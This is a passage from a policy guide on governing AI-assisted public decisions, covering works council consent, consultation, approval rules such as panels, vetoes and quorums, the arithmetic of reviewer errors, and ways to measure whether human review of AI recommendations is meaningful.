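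If the two sides can't agree, either can take the matter to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they choose an impartial chair, or a labour court appoints one. The members vote first without the chair. If there is no majority, they discuss the matter again and the chair votes too. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement, so the works council can stop the employer from acting alone but can't block the system forever.

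A works council's silence has different effects under the same Act. A works council that doesn't answer a proposal for monitoring software has not agreed to it. But when a company with more than 20 employees wants to hire someone, the works council has one week to object in writing, after which its silence counts as consent. A registry entry for software that ranks applicants may need both rules, one for introducing the software and the other for each hire.

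The registry can trigger the duty to get consent. To show that a caseworker reviewed a claim, the office logs which documents she opened and for how long. Managers could also use those logs to measure her speed. A German employer would need an agreement with its works council about who may see the logs and whether managers may use them to assess staff. German public offices have staff councils instead, under separate laws that sometimes give them weaker powers, so a public body has to check which law applies.

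| Duty | Place in the registry | If someone refuses or does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(7): inform workers | Required step before launch | The employer may proceed once it has informed them |
| AI Act, Article 27: assess effects on rights | Required step before first use | The authority receives the results but holds no veto under this article |
| M-25-21: seek feedback | Users and the public are consultees | The agency may proceed after considering the feedback it received |
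| English public consultation | The people consulted are consultees | The body may proceed, but must have considered the replies |
| Works Constitution Act, section 87 | The works council is a veto holder | The system stays off until the council agrees or the conciliation board decides |
| Directive 3000.09: senior approval | Each official is a veto holder | The weapon does not move to the next stage without a waiver |

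### Whether consultation changes anything

Critics object that officials consult after they have made up their minds, and Australia's recent record is good evidence of this. Lynda Henderson, an aged-care consultant, served on the working group that helped design the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to HelloCare (2026), she says the group intended the tool to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments, but the final version gave assessors no say in the result. Aged Care Guide reports that the department did not consult providers or consumer advocates before it removed the override.

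Australia's Human Rights Commission made a similar complaint about the disability bill, according to Head Topics' *Australia's Human Rights Commission Raises Concerns Over Labor's Disability Laws*. The commission saw little evidence of targeted consultation on the bill's specific measures and noted that the next round of consultation would come after the law had settled the policy.

Going to court can also be a weak remedy. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Haringey council had consulted unlawfully on cuts to council tax relief, because it had misled residents about the alternatives. The court did not order the council to consult again, since the scheme had been running for more than a year.

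Objections eventually had some effect on Australia's aged-care system. After complaints, an open letter from 21 federal politicians and a Senate vote to restore human judgement, the government promised the new review route and an independent inquiry. But much of that pressure came from people who could investigate or legislate, and it came after older people had lived with the results for months. These cases suggest that consultation achieves little when the system's owner can redesign it afterwards without going back to the people consulted. They don't show how often consultation works, because proposals that officials improve in response to comments rarely make the news.

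A registry can close that gap by recording which version of the system people commented on and requiring the owner to answer each main objection in writing. Any later change to the AI role field should reopen the consultation. Restricting the aged-care override was such a change, so under this rule the department would have had to consult the working group, the providers and the advocates about it before launch.

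## Choosing an approval rule: sole approvers, panels, quorums and vetoes

After deciding who must take part in a decision, an organisation has to settle how many of them must agree. It can state the approval rule exactly by listing every group whose agreement is enough. If Ana, Ben and Carla decide by "two of three", there are four such groups: the three pairs and all three people together. A veto holder is anyone who belongs to every such group. Nobody has a veto under "two of three", because the other two can always approve without them. Under a "two of two" rule, such as the AI Act's for biometric matches, both people have a veto.

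Listing every group that can approve a decision can reveal a veto that nobody meant to create. Suppose a suspension needs approval from the head of claims and either the caseworker or the fraud analyst. The head of claims is in every group and so has a veto. If the analyst leaves and the office doesn't fill the post, the caseworker has a veto too, although nobody has changed the rule.

### Counting the errors

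Suppose *n* reviewers examine a recommendation independently, each approves it with probability *p*, and the rule requires at least *k* approvals. The probability that the group approves is

Σ *C*(*n*, *j*) · *p*ʲ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, added up for *j* from *k* to *n*,

where *C*(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, apply the formula once to good proposals and once to bad ones, because a competent reviewer approves good proposals more often.

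In the benefits office, a bad recommendation is one to suspend an honest claimant. Suppose three reviewers each independently approve 30% of bad recommendations and 90% of good ones. Exactly two of them can approve a bad one in three ways, each with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063, for a total of 0.189. All three approve it with probability 0.027. A "two of three" rule therefore lets through 21.6% of bad recommendations.

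| Rule | Bad recommendations approved | Good recommendations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 65.7% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 2.7% | 27.1% |

Requiring approval from two of three reviewers leads to fewer wrongful approvals and fewer wrongful refusals than relying on a single reviewer. Requiring all three to approve reduces wrongful approvals further but increases wrongful refusals. If staff can take a refused suspension to another colleague until one approves it, the office in practice has an "any one of three" rule, a rule that probably nobody would choose for suspensions.

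To choose between a majority and unanimity, the office has to compare the harm of a wrongful suspension with the harm of a missed fraud. Suppose that out of 1,000 flagged claims, 600 are fraudulent and 400 are honest. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority would spare about 76 honest claimants a suspension but let payments continue on about 146 more fraudulent claims. Unanimity is therefore better if a wrongful suspension is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a missed fraud. An office that chooses a majority is implicitly judging a wrongful suspension to be less bad than that.

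Sah and Stiglitz show that majority rule is best when reviewers are as likely to approve a bad proposal as to reject a good one and the average proposal would break even. A stricter rule becomes more attractive as bad proposals become more common or more harmful.

They also show that a larger committee should require more approvals, though the number should rise by less than one for each new member. Under "two of three", 21.6% of bad recommendations get through. Adding a fourth reviewer while still requiring two approvals raises that to 34.8%. Requiring three of the four to approve lowers it to 8.4% and blocks 5.2% of good recommendations. An organisation that adds a reviewer for safety should therefore check whether it also needs to raise the threshold.

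### Saving reviewers' time

Every extra reviewer takes time from something else. If the benefits office had three caseworkers read every claim without hiring anyone, each would have 80 seconds per claim instead of four minutes. If the rush led each of them to approve 60% of bad recommendations, a majority vote would let through 64.8%, more than twice as many as one unhurried reviewer would.

Calling in a third reviewer only when the first two disagree saves time. If all three judge independently, the error rates are the same as for "two of three", because the third opinion matters only when the others are split. In the benefits office, the average number of reviews would fall from three to 2.4 for each bad recommendation and 2.2 for each good one. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a similar process in Germany's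 breast-screening programme, where two radiologists read each scan independently and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow.

A chain of signatures, in which each manager sees only what the previous one approved, also saves time. In theory it has the same error rates as unanimity, and the first reviewer stops 70% of the bad recommendations. But later managers know that someone has already approved the case, so they may judge it less independently than the formula requires.

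### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

The mathematical case for panels goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. Under these assumptions, if each reviewer catches 70% of bad recommendations, a majority vote would catch 78% with three reviewers and 92% with eleven.

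The weak point of a panel is that its reviewers may not be independent, even if they never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who see the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake, even when they vote in secret. For example, three caseworkers in separate rooms may all approve a suspension because the file contains a bank record belonging to someone else with the claimant's name.

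Misleading files also undermine Condorcet's other assumption, that each voter is right more often than not. A reviewer who is right about most claims may be wrong about most claims with a false bank record, and then a majority does worse than one reviewer. If three reviewers each independently approve 60% of these claims, a majority vote will approve 64.8%.

To see how much shared errors matter, suppose that the benefits office's three reviewers share a single judgement half the time, perhaps because they all defer to the fraud score, and judge independently the other half. Unanimity then lets through

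0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2.7% = 16.35%

of bad recommendations, six times as many as before. A majority lets through 25.8%, only slightly fewer than the 30% for one reviewer. In this example, unanimity is still the better choice when a wrongful suspension is more than 1.9 times as bad as a missed fraud. The rules give identical results whenever the reviewers share a judgement, so the choice between them matters half as much as before.

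*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth, judged by how much its share of "yes" votes varies. With *n* members and a correlation of γ between any two votes, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ).

For the three reviewers who share a judgement half the time, γ is 0.5, so they are equivalent to one and a half independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers who share judgements just as often could never raise that number above two. At a correlation of 0.1, a panel of a thousand is equivalent to only about ten independent reviewers.

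Agreement among many advisers can also mislead. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between their underlying judgements, all 14 were wrong in about 1.5% of cases.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the overlap in real AI systems. They had 28 language models approve or reject items with known answers, such as computer programs that might contain a fault, and collected 174,384 votes. Asking the same model three times and taking the majority gained almost nothing. Among the models with downloadable weights, even those from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6 between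 their underlying judgements. In Li and Hai's simplest model, the error rate of an unlimited majority is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ),

where *p* is each judge's accuracy, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each judge is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, the majority is still wrong in about 14% of cases, compared with 20% for a single judge.

Li and Hai also compared ways of choosing the threshold. Basing it on how serious each type of error is, rather than always using a majority, reduced their measure of loss from 60.25 to 52.50. Also allowing for correlation between reviewers' errors reduced it to 50.77 and changed the chosen threshold in about 41% of cases. The reviewers were language models answering test questions, so the figures may not apply to caseworkers. Still, they suggest that an organisation should compare how serious the two types of error are before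 it tries to measure how far its reviewers' mistakes overlap.

AI can also cause human reviewers to make overlapping errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) warns that people who consult the same few models may absorb the models' biases, so that individual mistakes no longer cancel out. Changing suppliers won't help if their models make similar mistakes.

The most direct remedy is to give reviewers different evidence. In the benefits office, one caseworker could examine the bank records and another could telephone the claimant before seeing the fraud score. This may help more than adding a third caseworker who reads the same screen.

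### What a veto costs

Each additional veto holder can block good decisions as well as bad ones. If five veto holders each wrongly object to 5% of good decisions, independently of one another, together they block 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% of them. Ten veto holders would block 40.1%. Each would still look reasonable individually, having approved 19 out of 20 good decisions.

Limiting the grounds for a veto can help more than removing veto holders. If five people hold vetoes and narrower grounds cut the share of good decisions each wrongly objects to from 5% to 1%, together they would block 4.9% of good decisions. Reducing the number of veto holders to two, on the original grounds, would still block 9.8%.

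Political scientists have studied the same problem in governments. Tsebelis (1995) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo, such as a president or a chamber of parliament. Change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, as their positions move further apart, and as the members within each collective veto player think more alike. A review published by the Independent Institute traces the basic point about the number of veto players to Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962).

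For a registry, Tsebelis's point about disagreement means that a second lawyer who always agrees with the first adds little delay but also little protection. A lawyer and a budget manager with separate vetoes will block more decisions, because the lawyer may refuse suspensions that save money and the budget manager may refuse to pay for proper investigation of claims.

Vetoes can also change how people vote. *Flexibility in committee size* (Ben-Yashar, 2024) describes an argument by Feddersen and Pesendorfer that jurors who must be unanimous may vote against their own beliefs. A juror's vote to convict changes the verdict only if all the others have voted to convict. A doubtful juror may therefore reason that the other eleven must have seen something convincing, and go along. Secret ballots don't prevent this, because the juror can follow the reasoning without seeing any votes. If reviewers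 in the benefits office thought the same way, unanimity would let through more than 2.7% of bad recommendations. Asking each reviewer for a written reason before the office combines the answers would at least make it harder to rely on what the others might have seen.

### What happens when nobody agrees

A veto keeps the default in place, so it protects the person affected only if the default is safe for them. Suppose a county continues a claimant's payments until everyone on a panel approves a suspension. Each panel member's veto then protects the claimant. If the county instead set its software to freeze payments as soon as it flagged a claim, and required the same people to approve their release, the claimant would go without money for as long as any one of them refused.

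The owner of a registry entry should therefore ask what would happen to the affected person if no decision were made. If that person would be seriously harmed, the owner should change the default outcome before giving anyone a veto. Sometimes neither outcome is safe. When a child may be in danger at home, for example, either leaving or removing the child can do lasting damage. A majority vote with a short deadline would be better for such a decision than several vetoes.

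Requiring unanimous agreement lets any one person block a decision, so it suits starting an AI system but not stopping one. If three managers must all agree to launch the fraud model, any one of them can keep an unsafe system out of use. Requiring all three to agree to switch it off would also let one manager keep a faulty system running. Any one of them should therefore be able to stop it, as long as the office can process claims by hand in the meantime. Restarting it should again require all three to agree.

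### Quorums and required kinds of member

A group's approval rule also has to specify who must be present. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve most federally funded research on people. Under *IRB functions and operations*, section 46.108 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a majority of the board's members must be present at the meeting, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. A study passes only if a majority of the members present approve it. The Food and Drug Administration's rule is the same, according to UC San Diego's *Quorum* (2025). Neither rule applies to expedited reviews, which don't need a full meeting.

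A board of nine therefore needs five members present, and three of those five can approve a study. If all nine attend, approval takes five votes. An abstention has the same effect as a refusal, because approval requires a majority of the members present, not just of those who vote.

The nonscientific member is a required participant without a veto. That role suits someone whose perspective the organisation wants to hear without giving them the final say.

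Under a quorum rule, when only the minimum number attend, anyone who is about to lose the vote can block the decision by leaving. A review board's only nonscientific member can do so however many attend, because the quorum must include a nonscientific member. *IRB Policy 3.2 Quorum* (2025), from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, bars the board from taking further votes until it restores the quorum. A registry entry can deal with this by naming a substitute for each required kind of member and setting a date for a second meeting.

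UAMS also postpones a study if nobody present has the background to review research on the type of participant involved. A panel that approves changes to the benefits office's fraud threshold could use both ideas. Its quorum might be three of five members, including one who works directly with claimants and one who understands how the model produces its scores. Without those two membership requirements, three members of the data team could meet and approve their own proposal.

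### Do second checkers help?

Some experiments suggest that a second person helps a great deal. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search 320 simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in visual noise. A tenth of the images contained one. In the first experiment, neither member of a pair saw the other's marks. The pairs found 71% of the targets, counting a target if either member marked it, while people working alone found 40%. Two people who each independently found 40% would be expected to find about 64% between them. The pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6, as the formula predicts when either person can raise an alarm alone.

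In the second experiment, inspectors who went second saw marks that appeared to come from a very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for those who went first. In the last quarter of the test, the supposed partner stopped marking targets. Even then, the pairs found 67% of them, compared with 36% for people working alone. Showing the first person's answer made the second person quicker but didn't remove the benefit of working in pairs. The participants were mostly students who worked for about an hour, so the experiments can't show what happens after months of routine checking.

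Cymek reviews earlier studies of people checking automated systems, which had less encouraging results. In two aviation studies, pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than people working alone. In a simulated chemical plant, people checked automated decisions less often when they shared the job with a partner. In one of those experiments, both partners together checked no more decisions than one person alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Cymek suggests that it may be worse when people have several tasks at once. A caseworker who clears AI flags between phone calls works more like that than like someone who spends an hour looking for letters.

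Workplaces also find it hard to keep two checks separate. At a Sydney children's hospital whose policy required independent double-checks for most medicines, observers watched nurses give 3,563 doses covered by the rule. The nurses checked only 36 independently. For more than nine doses in ten, one nurse told the other something about the medicine or dose before the other checked it. Errors were about as common with a double-check as without one, and each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check doses that didn't require it, perhaps because they did this when they were unsure.

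Discussion can make a panel rely more on AI. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with the help of a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. Some decided alone, while others had to reach a consensus in an online chat. The groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and were not significantly more accurate. Some groups used the AI's prediction to settle disagreements. A registry can prevent this by requiring reviewers to record their own answers before they discuss the case, and by naming a person to break ties.

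### Using AI to decide who needs a second reader

An organisation can also reserve second checks for the cases most likely to need them. The MASAI trial tested this in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every scan. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the normal procedure or to one in which an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the system marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring scans.

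Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, report that the AI-supported group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the normal group. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. The rate of false positives, in which a healthy woman is called back for more tests, was not significantly higher with AI support.

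The danger is that the AI gives a cancer a low score and the only radiologist who reads the scan misses it. Such cancers tend to appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the group screened normally. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse, which allowed a rate up to 20% higher. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

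MASAI is much stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment, but it tested two changes at once. The AI system decided how many people read each scan and showed them where to look, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the improvement. Every scan also had at least one human reader, so the results don't support removing people from low-risk cases.

A benefits office that copied this approach would need its own version of the interval cancer rate. Doctors eventually learn about most cancers that screening missed, but the office may never learn about a wrongful suspension if the claimant doesn't appeal. It would therefore have to investigate a random sample of the suspensions that only one person reviewed.

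### Matching the rule to the error

An organisation can estimate its reviewers' error rates by giving them past cases for which it now knows the correct answers. If it has no such cases, it can still decide whether it considers wrong approvals or wrong rejections worse, and what happens to people while they wait for a decision.

| Situation | Suitable rule | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither error does lasting harm | A sole approver | Whether that person has enough time for each case |
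| Acting wrongly is the worse error, and waiting is safe | Two of two or three of three | Whether the reviewers rely on the same evidence |
| Failing to act is the worse error | Any one of several people can act | Staff asking around until someone agrees |
| Both errors are about equally serious | Two of three, or two with a third if they disagree | Reviewers seeing each other's answers too early |
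| One specialist can recognise a particular danger, such as a breach of the law | A majority, plus a veto for that specialist on stated grounds | The specialist using the veto for other purposes |
| A group might overlook the people affected | A quorum that includes someone who knows their situation | Decisions stalling when that person is absent |
| A few serious cases are hidden among many routine ones | One reviewer for most cases and two for those with high risk scores | Errors among the cases with low scores |

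## How much human participation is enough

People can satisfy an approval rule by signing, without influencing the decision. Legal tests often depend on whether human involvement was "meaningful", but nobody can check that against a record. A registry needs measurable conditions, such as how many minutes a reviewer had for each case. An organisation's belief that its staff are deciding is not enough, because many British employers wrongly believed this about their own staff.

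### Recruiters who thought they were deciding

Between March 2025 and January 2026 the ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The tools commonly gave each applicant a score for "fit", based on application forms and skills tests. Employers argued that a person made the decision, because hiring managers had to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and choose by hand who went through to the next stage. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of applicants near the bottom.

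In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the green applicants, may read some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time.

A manager can decide about the successful applicants and pass on the software's decisions about the rest. If 20 approved applicants get ten minutes each and 80 refused applicants get five seconds each, the average is just over two minutes, which hides how little time most applicants got. A registry should therefore record review times separately for approvals and refusals.

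Asking organisations whether they check their AI doesn't show whether human participation is enough either. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% said they did so significantly. The recruiters would probably have said the same. In a separate survey of 1,000 British personnel and recruitment professionals, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

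Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) shows that the regulator was already telling reviewers not to apply recommendations "routinely". Employers had years to act on that advice, which suggests they needed something more specific.

### Six conditions to measure

The ICO's legal criteria describe what a reviewer should be able to do. A registry also has to state how anyone would know.

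| Condition | What the entry should require | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The reviewer sees the evidence behind the recommendation and can obtain facts the system lacks | How often reviewers open the evidence or seek more |
| Competence | The reviewer can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one | Results on past cases with known answers |
| Time | A minimum for each case, set by timing careful reviews | Minutes available and minutes used, separately for approvals and refusals |
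| Authority | The reviewer can change the outcome without permission or penalty | How often managers reverse overrides, and on what grounds |
| Independence from the score | The reviewer records a provisional answer before seeing the score | How often a wrong score changes a right answer |
| Timing | The review ends before the decision takes effect | The recorded times of both events |

A reviewer has to meet all six. An hour for each case is no use to someone who can't change the outcome.

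Independence is the hardest to arrange, because the AI's score is usually the first thing on the screen. Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations are less dependable. They can make people rely on the AI more, but they help when checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

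Provisional answers also make automation bias measurable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a measure that counts the cases in which someone abandons a correct first judgement for wrong advice. Suppose the benefits office's log contains 50 claims on which the caseworker was right at first and the model was wrong. If she changed her answer on 20 of them, the score misled her 40% of the time. However, working through each claim before seeing the score takes her longer. An office that doesn't have time to do this for every claim could hide the score on a random tenth of them, and would at least learn how far it sways her on the others.

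Hiding the score achieves little if the reviewer asks another AI system. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a news report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

### Do people improve on the AI?

Even a reviewer who meets every condition may not improve decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies. These policies depend on people being able to oversee the algorithms, but the evidence suggested that people mostly couldn't and that their overrides often made decisions worse. Green worried more that a nominal overseer makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and gives the agency somebody to blame. Green proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they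 use an algorithm.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review reports each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results.

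| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

On average, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. One group of researchers tested people with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI, so the pair did better than either would have alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

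In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, the arrangement most registry entries describe. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence in its answer made no significant difference.

AI has improved greatly since mid-2023, so the last row of the table probably applies to many more decisions now. This is a reason not to let people override AI freely, at least on the performance measures the experiments used, but it doesn't settle whether to have a reviewer. Where the law requires a person to decide, AI can't decide alone, so the first row applies.

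The experiments may also underestimate how well people can work with AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people can't adapt how they work with the AI in experiments that don't help them learn. Many real reviewers have the same problem. A caseworker who never hears which suspensions turned out to be wrong can't learn when to distrust the score, so the registry should require the office to tell her.

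### Oversight and discrimination

Legislators also expect reviewers to stop unfair recommendations. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between applicants for a job or a loan in 12 pairs, and earned more if one of their chosen applicants had done well at arithmetic or repaid more money.

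A third of the professionals chose alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that did not use either. The researchers told people which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

People followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. People who chose without AI favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also biased choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. So the AI's bias affected the final decisions even though a professional who had been warned made every one.

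Yet these people often disagreed with the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they were averse to algorithms rather than too trusting, and overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. An employer that measured only how often its staff disagreed with the software could have mistaken this for effective oversight.

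In follow-up interviews, 13 participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. A registry entry that reads "check for bias" doesn't give them that guidance. Comparing outcomes for men and women, or for different nationalities, every quarter would help more. Doing this separately for the AI's recommendations and the reviewers' final decisions would show which of the two introduced a gap.

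The experiment used small payments and short profiles, so it can't show how much discrimination reviewers cause or prevent at work. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of people, AI and the two combined in hiring.

### Which reviewers catch errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Many offices add that extra effort by letting staff approve with one click but requiring a written justification when they refuse. The registry should require a written reason for approvals as well as refusals.

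Who the reviewer is also matters. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gave cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public an identification task with advice from an AI. When the task was easy and the advice wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. The cadets' training might explain the gap, or the academy might select people who are less easily swayed. Background in AI, beliefs about AI and practice scores made no significant difference, so a course on how AI works may not be the best preparation for a reviewer.

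Experts can also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points out and 55% of those that were four points out. Even when they caught an error, they rarely changed their own ratings, so an office should measure whether reviewers act on errors as well as notice them.

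People do better when the AI helps them find evidence they can check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that supplied citations to people reviewing debt cases in which a court may rule against someone who never responded. Reviewers checked requirements such as the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. With the tool, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, spent over 25% less time on each requirement, and made 48% fewer mistakes about the address. A benefits office could do something similar by having its model point to the bank entries behind a flag instead of displaying "suspend payment".

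### When overrides make results worse

Whether a reviewer reduces the number of errors depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes. The reviewer reduces errors only if

*e* · *c* > (1 − *e*) · *f*.

Suppose an office receives 400 AI recommendations a day, of which 16 (4%) are wrong. If its reviewers performed like the experts in *EduPanel* and overrode the AI whenever they disagreed with it, they would correct about 7 of the 16 errors and wrongly change about 38 of the 384 correct recommendations. The office would then have about 47 errors instead of 16. Overrides by these reviewers would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

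The same people would do well in the benefits office if 400 of every 1,000 flagged claims came from honest claimants, as in the earlier example. They would prevent 176 wrongful suspensions and let 60 frauds continue.

The office should also weigh how much harm each kind of error does, since the two are seldom equally bad. At a 4% error rate, these reviewers would still be worth having if each error they corrected would have done more than about five and a half times as much harm as each one they introduced. That is easy to believe when the corrected error is a mistaken eviction.

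An office can also lower *f* directly. It could require reviewers to cite a fact the system lacked or misread whenever they override it, and send the case to a second person if they can't.

### Measuring capacity

Capacity is the easiest thing to check because it needs no data about individual reviewers. If a careful review takes 12 minutes, 400 cases a day take 80 hours. Four reviewers with six hours each have 24 hours, or 3.6 minutes a case. They can carefully review only 120 cases, so at least 280 people a day don't get the review described in the entry. The office needs 14 reviewers, fewer cases to review or a revised entry.

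The 12 minutes should come from timing people who do the job carefully. If managers instead divide the staff time they have by the number of cases, every office will appear to have enough staff.

An office can decide whether the extra reviewers are worthwhile by comparing the time they take with the time lost to a missed error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes this comparison in an experiment, though its reviewer is an AI. Looking up a line in a draft takes 3 minutes, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking all nine lines therefore takes 27 minutes, and saves time overall if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contain an error. In the office with a 4% error rate, a 12-minute review that catches every error saves time if a missed error would waste more than five hours. If the review catches only 44% of errors, the threshold rises to about eleven hours. Correcting a wrongful suspension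 could easily take the claimant and the office longer than that.

Enough time does not guarantee a good review, because what reviewers do with the time also matters. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught none of the planted errors when it could look nothing up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but it would help if a registry entry listed the checks a reviewer must make as well as the time allowed.

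### Override rates

The override rate limits how many errors reviewers can catch. If the AI is wrong in 4% of cases and reviewers override 1%, they catch at most a quarter of its errors. In the office with 400 cases, that is 4 overrides against 16 errors. Reviewers may catch fewer, because some overrides may be mistakes. If two of the four are, reviewers have corrected two errors and introduced two, and the office has paid for a day's review without reducing errors.

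The calculation needs an estimate of the AI's error rate. The office can get one by having someone thoroughly investigate a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's recommendations. Without this estimate, the office can't tell whether a low override rate means that the AI is rarely wrong or that reviewers aren't checking its recommendations.

If a manager sets a target of 4%, reviewers can meet it by changing 16 recommendations a day without correcting a single error. The easiest to change are the ones nobody will complain about, such as applications just below the cut-off, so reviewers could add 16 new errors a day. If the manager sets a maximum rate instead, a reviewer who has reached it by Thursday will approve every recommendation that arrives on Friday, even the wrong ones.

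A change in the override rate should prompt an investigation. If overrides fall from 4% to 1% in a month, somebody should find out whether the model improved or the workload grew. A persistently high rate needs attention too. Green warned that expecting frequent overrides does not fix a bad model. An office whose staff reject a third of a model's recommendations should repair the model or stop using it.

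### Planted errors

The most direct test is to mix cases with known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many the reviewer misses. The office should use realistic errors, ideally ones the system has made before, and must make sure that no planted case affects a real person, whatever the reviewer decides. It should also count objections to correct recommendations, or reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

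A small test with planted errors can't show that reviewers' miss rate is very low. If reviewers catch all 60 planted errors, a true miss rate of about 5% is still barely plausible, because reviewers who miss 5% of errors would have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60. As a rule of thumb, after *n* tests without a miss, the true miss rate could be as high as 3/*n*, so showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 planted errors, all caught. If four people split the 60 equally, each reviewed only 15, and any one of them could be missing about 18% of errors.

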